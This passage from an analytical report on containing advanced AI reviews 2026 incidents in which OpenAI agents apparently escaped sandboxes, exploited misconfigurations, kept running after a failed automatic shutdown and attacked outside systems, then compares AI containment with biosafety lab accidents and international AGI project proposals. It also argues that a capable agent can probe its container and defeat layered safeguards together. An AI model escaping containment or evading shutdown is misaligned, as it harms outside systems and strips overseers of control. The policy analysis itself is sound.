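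News reports give different dates for the escape. KSL gives 2 September, but Kahn and TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* both take 20 September from OpenAI's incident report. Kahn's article, published on 26 September, also places the escape on the previous weekend, which fits 20 September. KSL's date is probably a misprint.

The harm was slight compared with July, and detection was far better. Monitoring flagged the breach in 15 minutes, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). But the automatic shutdown system failed, and the model kept running for another two and a half hours. In August OpenAI had said that staff should pause an activity if they could not dismiss a severe alert within 30 minutes, a fifth of the time this run continued.

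The September escape is in some ways more informative than what happened in July. In July, OpenAI could say that it had built its sandboxes for weaker models. By September it had spent weeks strengthening them against this kind of agent, but one gap was apparently still enough for an agent to escape. The escape also falls between the two kinds of failure. OpenAI later attributed it to a wrong setting, as at Irregular, but this time the agent had to find and exploit the fault.

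The September incident may also have extended beyond one agent and a chatbot. The research firm Transluce said it had evidence that an OpenAI agent might have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September. OpenAI had not replied to questions about this when Kahn wrote.

### Training on a copy of the web

OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models on 1 October. On 23 October it announced that it would train such models without live internet access, citing the state of alignment research, monitoring and internet security. The models now work with stored copies and simulated versions of the web, according to *OpenAI says it will no longer train … on the live internet* (Ammon News, 2026), a reprinted TechCrunch article. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut live web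 access for its internal evaluations two weeks before OpenAI's announcement.

An advantage of a stored copy of the web over a filtered connection is that a model can read a saved page but cannot log in to the real site, submit a form or attack the server behind it. Most of the cases that Anthropic described could not happen in such an environment.

Training models offline on stored pages and simulated services also has drawbacks. Stored pages go out of date, and a simulated shop or government office will behave differently from a real one in ways its designers did not anticipate. A model trained only on imitations may be worse at the real task. It may also learn to tell the imitations from the real thing, and then good behaviour offline would be weak evidence of how it will behave once customers connect it to the live web. The same objection applies to Hanson's 1998 plan for selecting AIs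 by their conduct in confinement, but it is stronger here because these models are meant for release.

OpenAI also had its strongest models attack the new environment. *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that the models found ways to escape from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet, and ways to communicate between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. It is much better for a company to learn of such weaknesses from its own tests than from Hugging Face, but the results also show that many remained after several weeks of strengthening.

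METR and Redwood Research, two outside organisations that evaluate AI safety, said on 22 October that they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, KSL reports.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes that developers should have to justify a training run before continuing it, at first with structured safety documents and eventually with full safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments like those used in aviation and nuclear power. The company admits that it cannot yet make safety cases for AI as rigorous as in those industries, because each new level of ability brings behaviour that nobody predicted. A safety case for the June sandboxes would presumably have said that they had no direct internet access, which was true but did not help.

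### Whether to pull the plug

All of these environments relied on software to restrict the agents, and all had permitted channels or connections that someone had left open. None was a true air gap, so their failure is little direct evidence about whether an air gap would hold.

An air gap would have protected Hugging Face, because the agents attacked it over a network. It would also have made the mistakes at Irregular and at Meta's tester less likely, since somebody would have had to plug in a cable rather than overlook a setting. But the agents also took control of part of OpenAI's own research network, and an air gap around the whole site would not have stopped that, or stopped agents from exchanging messages through a service inside it. It also would not have made the staff take the June alert more seriously. The UK institute could not have run the test it wanted behind an air gap, because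 the test depended on the live internet.

Security specialists, including Thiergart and colleagues, were calling for air gaps before July, mainly to stop theft by foreign states. The incidents of 2026 are a second reason for air gaps, because a network with no outside connection would also have kept these agents from reaching other people's machines.

People who have worked at the leading companies are more doubtful. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune in October that separating AI data centres from the internet would mean placing research teams "inside of data centers in Iowa or wherever else around the world". He wasn't sure the safety benefits would justify such a large burden on a company acting alone. An anonymous security engineer at OpenAI complained in September that nearly all of their posts on X drew five to ten comments about insecure sandboxes or asking why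 the company could not just unplug its models. Ammon News, which quotes both of them, notes that employees of the leading companies had called training in sandboxes without internet access nearly infeasible.

OpenAI then adopted a version of it within weeks, so the claim that it was infeasible looks overstated, at least for training. OpenAI's version is more limited than what Adler was describing, because it cuts the model off from the internet without cutting off the building. Researchers can presumably still start runs and read results from their desks through permitted channels, so they do not have to move to Iowa. Adler's doubt is also partly about competition. If every company had to isolate its data centres, none would lose ground to its rivals by doing so, although researchers would dislike the move just as much.

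A good deal of evidence supports the view that the failures were ordinary engineering problems. Wrong settings, a shared password, a shutdown system that did not work and an alert that staff dismissed are all familiar in computer security, and engineers know how to deal with each. OpenAI says it is as vital as ever to give each program as little access as possible, separate systems from one another and check identities properly, though it adds that nobody should assume any single control is fully robust. After July, it found that the same models were more than 100 times less likely to compromise outside systems during the test when it gave them the instructions and software that its customers' models use. Much of the danger therefore came from conditions that OpenAI had chosen, although any company that wants to measure a model's full abilities will need to use those conditions again.

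The difficulty with this view is that engineers have to find the faults before the agents do. Each new model may find weaknesses that the previous one missed, so a sandbox that passed its tests in spring may be unsafe by autumn. Companies can have their best models search for faults first, as OpenAI did in October, and this should work as long as those models are at least as capable as the ones being contained. It is least certain to work for a model stronger than any before it, because no equally capable model has tested its sandbox. A mistake would also be most serious in that case, and the argument for having no cable at all is strongest there.

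As of November, the leading companies had not gone that far. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on the 18th, still describes sandboxes as the way to contain models during research, with other safeguards around them.

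## What high-containment biology laboratories show

Records of highly capable agents in software sandboxes cover only a few months. Biologists have worked with dangerous organisms behind physical barriers for decades, and official investigators have closely examined several of the escapes. These laboratories provide the best evidence of how walls, filters and rules hold up when people work inside them every day.

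### Layers around a microbe

In a high-containment laboratory, the innermost barrier is the safety cabinet, a ventilated enclosure where workers open containers of live material. In common types, a fan draws air in past the worker's hands and pushes it out through filters that trap particles. The strictest type is sealed, and the worker reaches in through gloves fixed to its wall.

The room is the next barrier. Fans keep its air pressure below that of the corridor, so any leak draws air inwards, and staff enter through an airlock whose two doors never open together. They sterilise solid waste with pressurised steam in an autoclave. A double-ended autoclave passes through the wall, so staff load contaminated waste on one side and colleagues collect it sterile on the other. They treat liquid waste with heat or chemicals. Staff rules cover training, clothing, vaccination and what to do when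 somebody falls ill.

Even the best laboratory must let air, water, waste, samples and people cross these barriers. Biologists therefore add another safeguard when they can, by choosing a weakened organism that cannot live outside it.

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) set out four biosafety levels in *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition*. Each level adds containment requirements to those of the level below.

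| Level | Typical hazard | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| BSL-1 | Microbes that rarely harm healthy adults | Open benches, hand washing, basic rules |
| BSL-2 | Moderate hazards, such as salmonella | Restricted access, cabinets for work that may splash or create a mist |
| BSL-3 | Serious or fatal diseases that people can catch by breathing, such as tuberculosis | Cabinets for all open work, inward airflow, two sets of doors |
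| BSL-4 | Often fatal diseases with no vaccine or treatment, such as Marburg fever | Sealed cabinets or full-body suits with their own air supply, showers on leaving, treatment of all waste |

Lab Manager, a trade magazine, explains that a risk assessment determines the biosafety level, and that the same organism may need different levels depending on the procedure, volume and concentration. A laboratory can therefore need a higher level after changing its work, even if it handles the same microbes.

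### Asilomar

The idea of matching containment to estimated risk owes much to a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975. About 140 people, mostly scientists, met to decide how to resume recombinant DNA experiments that many of them had voluntarily paused the year before. The experiments had not hurt anyone, but scientists did not know whether a bacterium carrying genes from another species would be dangerous.

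The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) said researchers should make containment an essential part of an experiment's design and match its strength as closely as possible to the estimated risk. It sorted experiments into minimal, low, moderate and high risk, with physical precautions for each. It also called for biological barriers, which were host bacteria that could not survive in nature and DNA carriers that could grow only in those hosts. NIH guidelines issued the next year let researchers substitute one kind of barrier for the other to some extent, so an experiment using a host less able to survive in nature could be done with less physical containment.

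The microbiologist Roy Curtiss developed a weakened host strain of the gut bacterium *E. coli* that needed nutrients rarely found outside a laboratory. But the strain was so delicate that many researchers had trouble growing it.

Participants at the Asilomar conference also agreed that some experiments, including copying DNA from highly dangerous microbes, were too dangerous for any containment then available. They expected to revise their estimates, and over the following years the NIH relaxed its rules considerably as experience suggested that most of the work was safer than people had feared. Starting with strict rules did little harm because people had overestimated the hazard and the delay was short. Asilomar is much weaker evidence of what happens when the first estimate of a hazard is too low.

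### Smallpox on the floor above

The last natural case of smallpox occurred in Somalia in October 1977. On 24 August 1978, doctors diagnosed the disease in Janet Parker, a 40-year-old photographer at the University of Birmingham's medical school in England. She had not been abroad for a year, but she worked one floor above a smallpox laboratory. She died on 11 September.

Shooter (1980), in *Report of the Investigation into the Cause of the 1978 Birmingham Smallpox*, had no doubt that the laboratory's virus had infected Janet Parker but could not establish how it reached her. He thought it most likely that the virus drifted up a service duct, past badly fitting panels, to a small room where she made telephone calls several times a day. Alternatively, someone who visited both the laboratory and her floor might have carried it on their hands or clothes. The university disputed much of his account,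 and the route is still unexplained. Magistrates dismissed a prosecution of the university without publishing their reasons.

If Shooter was right, the staff's working practices failed and the room's design did little to compensate. Staff did some open work outside the safety cabinet and handled equipment outside the smallpox room with unwashed gloves. The room had no airlock, shower or double-ended autoclave, and the incubators and one of the centrifuges were in an outer room, so staff had to keep going in and out with live cultures. Shooter believed that no virus would have escaped if staff had followed the existing rules, but he concluded that human skill and behaviour should not replace physical barriers, because the missing facilities would have made the bad habits much harder to form.

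The authorities knew about the missing facilities. An inspector had visited for half a day in February 1976, when nobody was working in the smallpox room. He did not check the laboratory against the official safety code or notice the duct panel, and he recommended approval partly because the head of the laboratory, Henry Bedson, was known for being careful. Bedson then became busy with teaching and administration and seldom supervised the work. Inspectors from the World Health Organization (WHO) visited in May 1978 and were concerned about several safety measures, but they let the work go on until December, when the laboratory was due to give up smallpox. To finish in time, the staff took in 22 more strains and increased the pace of work perhaps tenfold. The laboratory did not seek the fresh clearance that its approval required for such a change.

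Parker infected only her mother, who had a mild case and recovered. Health officials traced, isolated and vaccinated Parker's close contacts, and disinfected places she might have contaminated. They had time to do this because smallpox symptoms usually take 10 to 12 days to appear and vaccination within three days of exposure generally protects. The laboratory had carefully vaccinated its own department but had not offered vaccination to the people upstairs.

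Two earlier outbreaks had been warnings. In 1966, a milder form of smallpox infected 73 people in the Birmingham area. The first was probably a photographer who worked in the studio Parker later used. Shooter found no record of a formal inquiry into how the photographer caught it, but he thought the Birmingham laboratory was the likely source and that an inquiry might have revealed this twelve years before Parker died. In 1973, two people died after smallpox escaped from a laboratory in London.

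### SARS and the samples people trusted

The severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) epidemic of 2002 and 2003 killed nearly 800 people. After it ended, the virus infected laboratory workers in three places within eight months.

The first was a 27-year-old researcher in Singapore, who fell ill in late summer 2003. According to WHO's *SARS case in Singapore linked to accidental laboratory contamination* (2003), he was studying West Nile virus in a laboratory that also handled the SARS virus, which had contaminated his samples. Investigators found several poor working practices. A hospital detected the case quickly, and he infected nobody else.

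In December a researcher in Taiwan caught SARS, probably while cleaning up laboratory waste. UN News' *WHO urges precautions in labs after worker in Taiwan, China, gets SARS* reports that he travelled to Singapore for a conference before he had any symptoms, and quarantined himself at home when he felt unwell the day he returned. Health officials followed his contacts, and again the virus did not spread further.

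The escape in Beijing in 2004 was worse. Staff at the National Institute of Virology used virus in a general laboratory after a treatment meant to inactivate it, without anyone having tested whether the treatment had worked. Infection Control Today's *Investigation into China's Recent SARS Outbreak Yields Important Lessons* gives this as the most likely cause. Walgate's *SARS escaped Beijing lab twice* reported eight confirmed or suspected cases and hundreds of people in quarantine by 26 April. The final count was nine cases and one death, the mother of an infected student.

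In Singapore and Beijing, the failure was in checking material that staff believed was safe and handled with fewer precautions. The high-containment room itself may have worked as designed. Stronger walls would not have helped, because people unknowingly carried the virus past them, much as staff or suppliers probably carried Stuxnet into Natanz.

Isolating patients worked well because people with SARS are most infectious when they are visibly ill. But investigators later found that two other workers at the Beijing institute had fallen ill in early February, more than two months before the alarm was raised. They apparently infected nobody, largely by luck.

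### The drains at Pirbright

Foot-and-mouth disease rarely affects people, but it spreads so fast among cattle, sheep and pigs that an outbreak can close a country's meat trade. On 3 August 2007, officials confirmed the disease on a farm in Surrey, England, near the Pirbright site, where a government institute and the drug company Merial both worked with the virus.

Live virus could have entered the drains that carried the site's liquid waste to final treatment, and contaminated waste water probably leaked out, according to the Health and Safety Executive's *Foot and Mouth outbreak in Surrey* (2007). The Independent's *Government lab blamed for foot-and-mouth* reports that tree roots had pierced the pipes, some manhole covers were badly sealed, and heavy rain probably brought the virus to the surface. The minister responsible said there was "no absolute certainty" about the cause and that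 no single factor could account for the outbreak, according to The Cattle Site's *Publication Of Reports Into Foot And Mouth Outbreak In Surrey*.

Containment failed at the waste treatment layer, in an underground part of the system that was easy to neglect. Staff could have followed every rule in the laboratory and still sent virus into a broken pipe. A later government review found "a creeping degradation of standards at Pirbright", as quoted in The Irish Times' *UK FMD blamed on 'shabby' facilities*. The site had a second accidental leak that November, even though everyone there knew what the first had done.

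Officials limited the outbreak to eight farms by restricting the movement of livestock and culling hundreds of animals. The British outbreak of 2001, which did not come from a laboratory, reached about 2,000 farms, partly because animals had carried the disease around the country before anyone noticed.

### A quarantine that was never needed

When NASA planned to bring astronauts and rocks back from the Moon, it faced a hazard that might not exist. It built the Lunar Receiving Laboratory in Houston to hold both, and kept the crews in quarantine for about three weeks. In a 2023 article in the journal *Isis*, the historian Dagomar Degroot found from the records that the system had leaked badly.

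The largest gap in Apollo 11's quarantine came before the crew reached the laboratory in Houston. After splashdown in 1969, the astronauts opened the capsule's hatch to the air in the Pacific, with lunar dust in the cabin. NASA could have had the sealed capsule lifted onto the ship but thought this too risky for the men inside. In Houston, sealed cabinets and their gloves failed repeatedly, and about two dozen workers had to join the quarantine after exposure to lunar material.

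Degroot found that officials had known about many of the weaknesses. They gave priority to the obvious danger to three astronauts over a remote danger to everyone on Earth. Their choice was understandable, since most scientists thought life on the Moon very unlikely, but any institution whose own people bear the burden of strict containment will be tempted to do the same. NASA ended the quarantine after Apollo 14. The quarantine seemed to have succeeded only because the Moon was lifeless, so containment can be faulty even when its record is uneventful.

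### Accidents per laboratory-year

Biology laboratories, unlike air gaps and AI sandboxes, have left enough records to estimate a rough accident rate. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity specialist Thomas Inglesby calculated one in a 2014 article in the journal *mBio* calling for a moratorium on experiments that could create new pandemic viruses. American laboratories that hold certain dangerous agents must register with the government and report infections. BSL-3 laboratories reported four infections in fewer than 2,044 laboratory-years, a rate of at least 0.2 per cent per laboratory per year.

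Most infections of laboratory workers do not spread further, so Lipsitch and Inglesby multiplied this rate by the chance that one worker infected with a transmissible influenza virus would start a pandemic. In published models, that chance ranges from about 5 to 60 per cent.

- At the low end, 0.2 per cent × 5 per cent = 0.01 per cent, or one pandemic in 10,000 laboratory-years.
- At the high end, 0.2 per cent × 60 per cent = 0.12 per cent, or about one in 800.

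Records from laboratories of the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases showed about one infection per year for every hundred full-time workers. The yearly rate for a laboratory with several workers would be higher.

The estimate rests on only four infections, so sampling error alone means the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.05 to 0.5 per cent, and unreported infections would raise it. The larger assumption is that a laboratory working on modified influenza has accidents as often as the average BSL-3 laboratory.

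Ron Fouchier, whose group in Rotterdam had made a bird flu strain that spread through the air between ferrets, rejected that assumption in the same journal in 2015. He pointed out that the reported infections involved bacteria and a fungus, not viruses, and that his laboratory had extra equipment, vaccinated staff, antiviral drugs and plans to isolate anyone exposed. After allowing for each safeguard, he estimated that his work would cause a pandemic less than once in 33 billion years.

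Fouchier was right that an average can mislead about an unusually good laboratory. But the lowest estimate by Lipsitch and Inglesby is more than three million times his figure, and such a low figure is credible only if the safeguards fail independently and the calculation omits nothing important. The workers in Singapore and Beijing did not know they were handling live SARS virus, so any safeguard that depended on their knowing was useless. A single mistake of that kind can defeat several safeguards at once. The estimate by Lipsitch and Inglesby is rough, but it is based on real accidents, including kinds nobody had planned for. Even at their lowest estimate, the risk adds up over many laboratories and years.

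### Organisms that nobody should make

In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, published in *Science* in December 2024, 38 scientists argued that no laboratory would be good enough to contain mirror bacteria, which nobody can yet build. Many of the molecules in living things come in left-handed and right-handed forms, and life on Earth uses only one form of each. Its proteins, for example, consist of left-handed building blocks. A mirror bacterium would have every such molecule reversed.

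The reversed chemistry should work as usual inside the cell, and the danger lies in how the cell would interact with other organisms. Immune systems detect ordinary bacteria largely by the shapes of their molecules, so they might fail to recognise the mirror versions. Viruses that kill bacteria would probably be unable to infect mirror cells, and predators might be unable to digest them. If the cells could live on nutrients that have no handedness, they might spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop them. The 38 scientists thought such a cell was at least ten years away. They concluded that nobody should create one, even with built-in biological safeguards, unless compelling evidence emerged that it would be safe.

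The scientists who warn against making mirror bacteria trust built-in safeguards less than the scientists at Asilomar did. A designer could make a mirror bacterium depend on a laboratory nutrient, but somebody else could later remove the dependence. The first working cell would also show others how to make more, and as with Drexler's sealed lab, that knowledge might get out even if the organism stayed inside.

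Some scientists doubt that a mirror cell would find enough food to thrive. Scientists have argued more about where research should stop. Mirror molecules are promising as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. Chemists can make these molecules without a living cell, but a mirror ribosome, the machine that assembles proteins, would make this much easier. It would also be a large step towards a mirror cell. Some researchers want to stop before building one, while others think it would be premature to give up the medical benefits.

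The case for a ban is unusually strong because researchers can get most of the benefits without the organism. If its spread would be global and irreversible, the small remaining benefit doesn't justify even a very low accident rate. Extending the argument to an AI system would require showing both that its escape would be as bad and that people could do without it. The second point is much harder to show for a system that can write software and discover drugs.

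### How far the comparison with AI goes

This record's lessons about people apply fairly directly to AI. Both fields depend on layers of protection, staff who follow tiresome rules, and managers who take small warnings seriously. The Birmingham laboratory expanded its work under an approval meant for a smaller operation, and a site approved for one AI model could just as easily run a stronger one later. Inspectors should watch people at work, and sites should need a new approval when their work changes.

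AI companies could also copy the practice of reporting. If they published both their containment failures and the hours their agents spent in sandboxes, outsiders could at least compare one company or one year with another.

Matching containment to hazard is harder to apply to AI. Biologists can grade a natural microbe from its history in patients, including how it spreads, how often it kills and whether a vaccine exists. A new AI model has no such history, so its developers have to choose a container before they run the tests that would show how strong it needs to be. The scientists at Asilomar were in a similar position, because they had to recommend containment for recombinant DNA experiments before they knew the risks.

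The comparison fails most seriously because an AI system can reason about its container. The smallpox virus's chance of getting through a loose panel in Birmingham depended on air currents and the habits of the staff, so a laboratory's accidents last year are a fair guide to its accidents next year. A capable AI agent can look for such a gap, try again after a failure, and learn from what it finds, as OpenAI's agents did in 2026. Layers of containment that fail independently against a virus can fail together if an agent waits for the right moment. A figure such as 0.2 per cent a year therefore has no useful meaning for an AI site, and even an accurate rate for one model might be a poor guide to the rate for its successor.

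An AI model could also spread faster than these pathogens did. In all three cases, inner barriers or checks failed, but people outside had days to trace contacts, isolate patients or kill livestock, and they kept the harm small. Parker fell ill 13 days before her diagnosis and still infected only one person. Once a copy of an AI model reached a suitable data centre, its new owner could make more within hours, and the copies could not be quarantined. The closest equivalent to a weakened organism is a model so large that it runs only on scarce, expensive chips. This limits where the model can spread for now, but a hostile state may already have the chips, and cheaper ones will become available.

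It is also easier for biologists to make sure that what they let out is safe. A vaccine maker can kill or weaken a virus before the product leaves the building, and a laboratory can test a sample for live virus by trying to grow it. The Beijing institute failed to do this, though the test was available. Nobody can inactivate an AI system's answer and keep it useful. Biologists face the same problem when the knowledge itself is dangerous. In 2011 an American advisory board asked Fouchier's group and another to leave details out of their papers on bird flu, regardless of the quality of their safety cabinets. The next year it agreed to the publication of revised versions.

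### Anthropic's AI Safety Levels

The best-known attempt to adapt biosafety levels to AI is Anthropic's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023. It set out AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each a set of safeguards for models above a certain capability. Anthropic committed to pausing if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI.

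At first "ASL" could refer to either a model or its safeguards. *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (Anthropic, 2024) limited the term to safeguards, which brought it closer to the biological usage, where a level describes how people work with a microbe. Anthropic defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail and left the higher levels largely undefined. It applied ASL-3 to some models from May 2025. The main ASL-3 measures are filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons, and security against the theft of weights. Anthropic did not require this security to stop sophisticated insiders. The scheme borrowed graded precautions from biology, but ASL-3 deals mostly with users and thieves, and only slightly with keeping a model inside.

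When Anthropic restructured the policy in February 2026, it explained that its thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than it had expected (Anthropic, 2026). Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. Longer laboratory trials took so much time that stronger models were available before they ended. Biosafety assessments rarely go out of date this quickly. Anthropic also argued that if it paused alone, developers with weaker protections would set the pace of AI development.

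Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July and was still the current version on Anthropic's policy page in early December. It keeps the ASLs as names for safeguards already in use. For more capable future models, it replaces lists of required controls with a description of the safety argument a developer should be able to make. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what other developers do from recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not promise to follow alone. It commits Anthropic to delaying development in certain circumstances, such as when the company has a clear lead, and says Anthropic would "strongly consider" a pause in others.

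The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that the February change broke promises that many people had based important decisions on. The objection has some force, because outsiders can check a list much more easily than an argument. Birmingham is also a caution, because its regulators had a detailed code but could waive parts of it for a scientist they trusted. Anthropic's answer is to publish regular risk reports and have outside experts review some of them, which should help if the reviewers are willing to disagree with the company.

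The strictest part of the policy concerns AI that could automate AI research. Anthropic considers this threshold met if its models could replace all its researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI is plausibly responsible for doubling the pace of progress. The policy recommends that developers then be able to stop even teams backed by leading states from stealing the weights. This means security roughly at RAND's level 4, which does not require complete network isolation. The policy also recommends internal controls that apply to everyone, including the chief executive.

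Anthropic announced on 10 November 2026 that it had met this threshold. In a filing quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company said it based the decision on what it expects from future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". A day earlier, it had reported, with some uncertainty, that its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. Anthropic's plan for this stage consists of ambitious security research, comprehensive logs of its AI development that other AI systems search for signs of trouble, systematic tests of its models' behaviour, and risk reports with outside review.

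## Proposals for a single isolated site

Anthropic's reason for not pausing on its own also applies to isolation. A company can isolate its own models more securely, but its rivals will continue their work without the same isolation. Two proposals from 2023 were meant to address this by moving the most dangerous AI research to one secluded site and banning it everywhere else.

### The island and the consortium

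The technology investor Ian Hogarth (2023) described a thought experiment called the Island in an essay for the Financial Times. He had backed more than 50 AI start-ups, and was angry that a few private companies were making decisions that could affect every life on Earth. Under his proposal, anyone who wanted to build "God-like AI", his term for a superintelligent system that learns and develops without supervision, would have to work in an air-gapped enclosure that was as secure as humanly possible. Building it anywhere else would be illegal. Companies could sell such a system "off-island" only once it was provably safe. Developers of narrower AI could work outside the Island, under rules like those for new drugs.

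Hogarth admitted that his proposal might sound like *Jurassic Park*, but his precedent was CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, which an intergovernmental organisation has run for about 70 years without a profit motive. CERN is good evidence that countries can share an expensive laboratory, but not that they can keep one secret or give it a monopoly, because CERN publishes its results and no treaty forbids a rival collider.

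Six months later, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, turned a similar idea into a plan for an institution that would be exclusive, focused on safety, highly secure and collective.

Exclusivity means only MAGIC could train models using more than a set amount of computation. Hausenloy and colleagues suggested a limit of 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic calculations a computer performs. Member countries would order cloud companies to refuse larger training runs and restrict exports of AI chips and the equipment for making them.

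Researchers at the site would start with models about as capable as GPT-4, the leading model of the time, and try to build equally capable ones that they could prove safe. They would move on to stronger models only after succeeding. If they failed, they would stop and wait for a breakthrough.

Under the security plan, sensitive systems would have no connection to outside networks, and guards, cameras and biometric locks would protect the building. Scientists would work in separate compartments, and the consortium would monitor their private lives. To keep them from passing on what they remember, the plan would make revealing secrets punishable by prison and ban them from similar projects after they leave.

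Hausenloy and colleagues cite the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs and employed about 130,000 people at its peak, as proof that a large project can be kept secret. The project stayed hidden from the American public, but the example is weakened by the fact that Soviet spies obtained the bomb's design. The Soviet Union tested a close copy in 1949.

The fourth feature, collective ownership, is meant to give countries a reason to accept the ban. Any country could join by treaty and share the benefits, beginning with scientific results such as new medicines. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that open membership conflicts with tight security, so they suggest that many countries join the ban while only a few people take part in the most advanced research.

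### Why the site needs the ban

The ban is needed because the site only limits what can get out. Without limits on what others can build, even a perfect site would keep a dangerous ability out of the world only until someone outside developed it.

The lag between closed models and open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, gives a rough idea of how long that would take. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag by finding, for each major open-weight release, when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a common index. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro came out on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 reached the same score. By 3 December, the lag had grown to 93 days because no better open model was available. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, using a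 different index, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months.

If Anthropic had put Claude Fable 5.1 in perfect physical isolation on its release date instead of releasing it, anyone could still have downloaded another model with the same score about two months later.

The real delay might have been longer. Raschka notes that companies may reach these scores privately before they release anything, and outside developers can learn much from a rival's public product that they could not learn from an isolated site. Equal scores also don't guarantee equal abilities. But even a year's lag would be short for a site whose researchers are supposed to wait for breakthroughs, and other closed developers could be closer behind than the open ones.

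A national ban would not add much time. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months if the United States paused alone, and that the next closest developer would catch up within a couple of years if both countries stopped together but did not enforce the halt elsewhere. In 2023 Hogarth thought China was unlikely to race ahead, partly because of American restrictions on chips. This may still be true, but a developer three months behind could make the island pointless without taking the lead.

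A site without a ban could even make matters worse, since the most careful developers would probably be the first to move in.

The ban also weakens with time, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power required falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a training run just under a fixed limit could, after three years, produce a model that would have needed 27 times as much computing power at the start. MAGIC would lower its limit over time to compensate. That would restrict new training, but nobody could recall the models people had already downloaded. Training DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model from early 2025, took roughly four times the computing power MAGIC's limit would have allowed.

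### What distance adds

A remote site needs an air gap as much as a site in a city does, because the water around it slows people and goods but not signals. A radio signal crosses 3,000 kilometres of ocean in a hundredth of a second and reaches the Moon in about 1.3 seconds. An AI system on the Moon with an open link to Earth could talk to people or break into servers much as it could from London, though each reply would take at least 2.6 seconds.

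Distance is more useful against anything a person has to carry. If staff leave on one flight a week instead of driving home every evening, guards can search each of them thoroughly. Intruders are easier to see on an empty coast, and spies have no neighbouring building from which to pick up stray radio emissions. Operators could also cut the power or destroy the machines, as in the harshest levels of the Guillotine design, without endangering a city.

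The delay imposed by a long voyage from an isolated site helps less with an AI model than with a disease. A traveller infected with smallpox usually falls ill within two weeks, so a long voyage would reveal the infection. It would not reveal a disk holding a model's weights, and the weights would work just as well after a month at sea.

Asimov's moral argument for an orbiting laboratory, that it would put only a few volunteers at risk, does not apply well to AI either. It works for hazards that spread outwards from their source and harm people nearby first. A model that gets onto the internet can reach people on the other side of the world as easily as people near the site.

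A remote site would also be expensive. Miotti (2026) writes in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* that the data centres that train and run powerful models use as much electricity as small cities. An island would need power stations that could supply that much, along with housing, supplies and repair crews, all of which would bring more traffic across the boundary.

These costs create pressure to work remotely. Hausenloy and colleagues thought the researchers need not all move to one place, since they could work remotely, and offered a network of fewer than ten laboratories as an alternative. But remote access gives an island site a two-way connection to the outside world, so the sea protects only the building. They suggested Singapore as the location because of its expertise, stability and good relations with both the United States and China. Singapore is a crowded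 city with one of the world's busiest ports, so they evidently cared more about neutrality than remoteness.

### From one place to one project

No government has publicly adopted either plan. Hogarth went on to chair the British government taskforce that became the AI Security Institute, which tests companies' models but does not house their development. Andrea Miotti, who had helped write the MAGIC plan, soon put more weight on the ban. A month after MAGIC, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed a treaty whose main provision was a worldwide limit on computing power. Miotti now runs ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns to prohibit superintelligence, and his 2026 article does not mention a consortium.

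Other writers have kept the idea of a single project but mostly dropped the single site. *AGI Governance Through Multi-Sovereign Deterrence* builds on MAGIC and proposes an international organisation to control computing resources. Uppsala University (2026) published a proposal for mid-sized economies to pool their resources and distribute the training of advanced models among them. A commission that advises the US Congress on China called in 2024 for a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, as *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) reports, but the programme's aim was to win a race rather than to contain the AGI.

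The most detailed recent version is Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a note its author describes as work in progress. The members would be the United States, eight allies and any others that wished to invest. They would ban training runs above 10^27 FLOP outside the project, a limit a thousand times higher than MAGIC's. Half the data centres would be in the United States and the rest in other founding countries. Leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches for the data centres. If the technology allowed, each founder would also hold part of the encrypted weights, and two-thirds of them would have to agree to unlock the model.

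These arrangements protect the project mainly from its own members. Forethought's main worry is that the United States might seize everything once AGI existed, which would be easy if everything were in one American building. Any host country would pose the same danger, and this is probably the main reason later plans have moved away from a single site. Spreading the project out makes containment harder, because it creates more boundaries to guard and more traffic between sites.

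The two plans also differ in speed. MAGIC would wait for proof of safety at each stage. Forethought's project would pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt, to build a lead that could later give it time to pause. This is a gamble because it would bring dangerous systems sooner, in the hope that the project will stop at the right moment.

### Control of the only site

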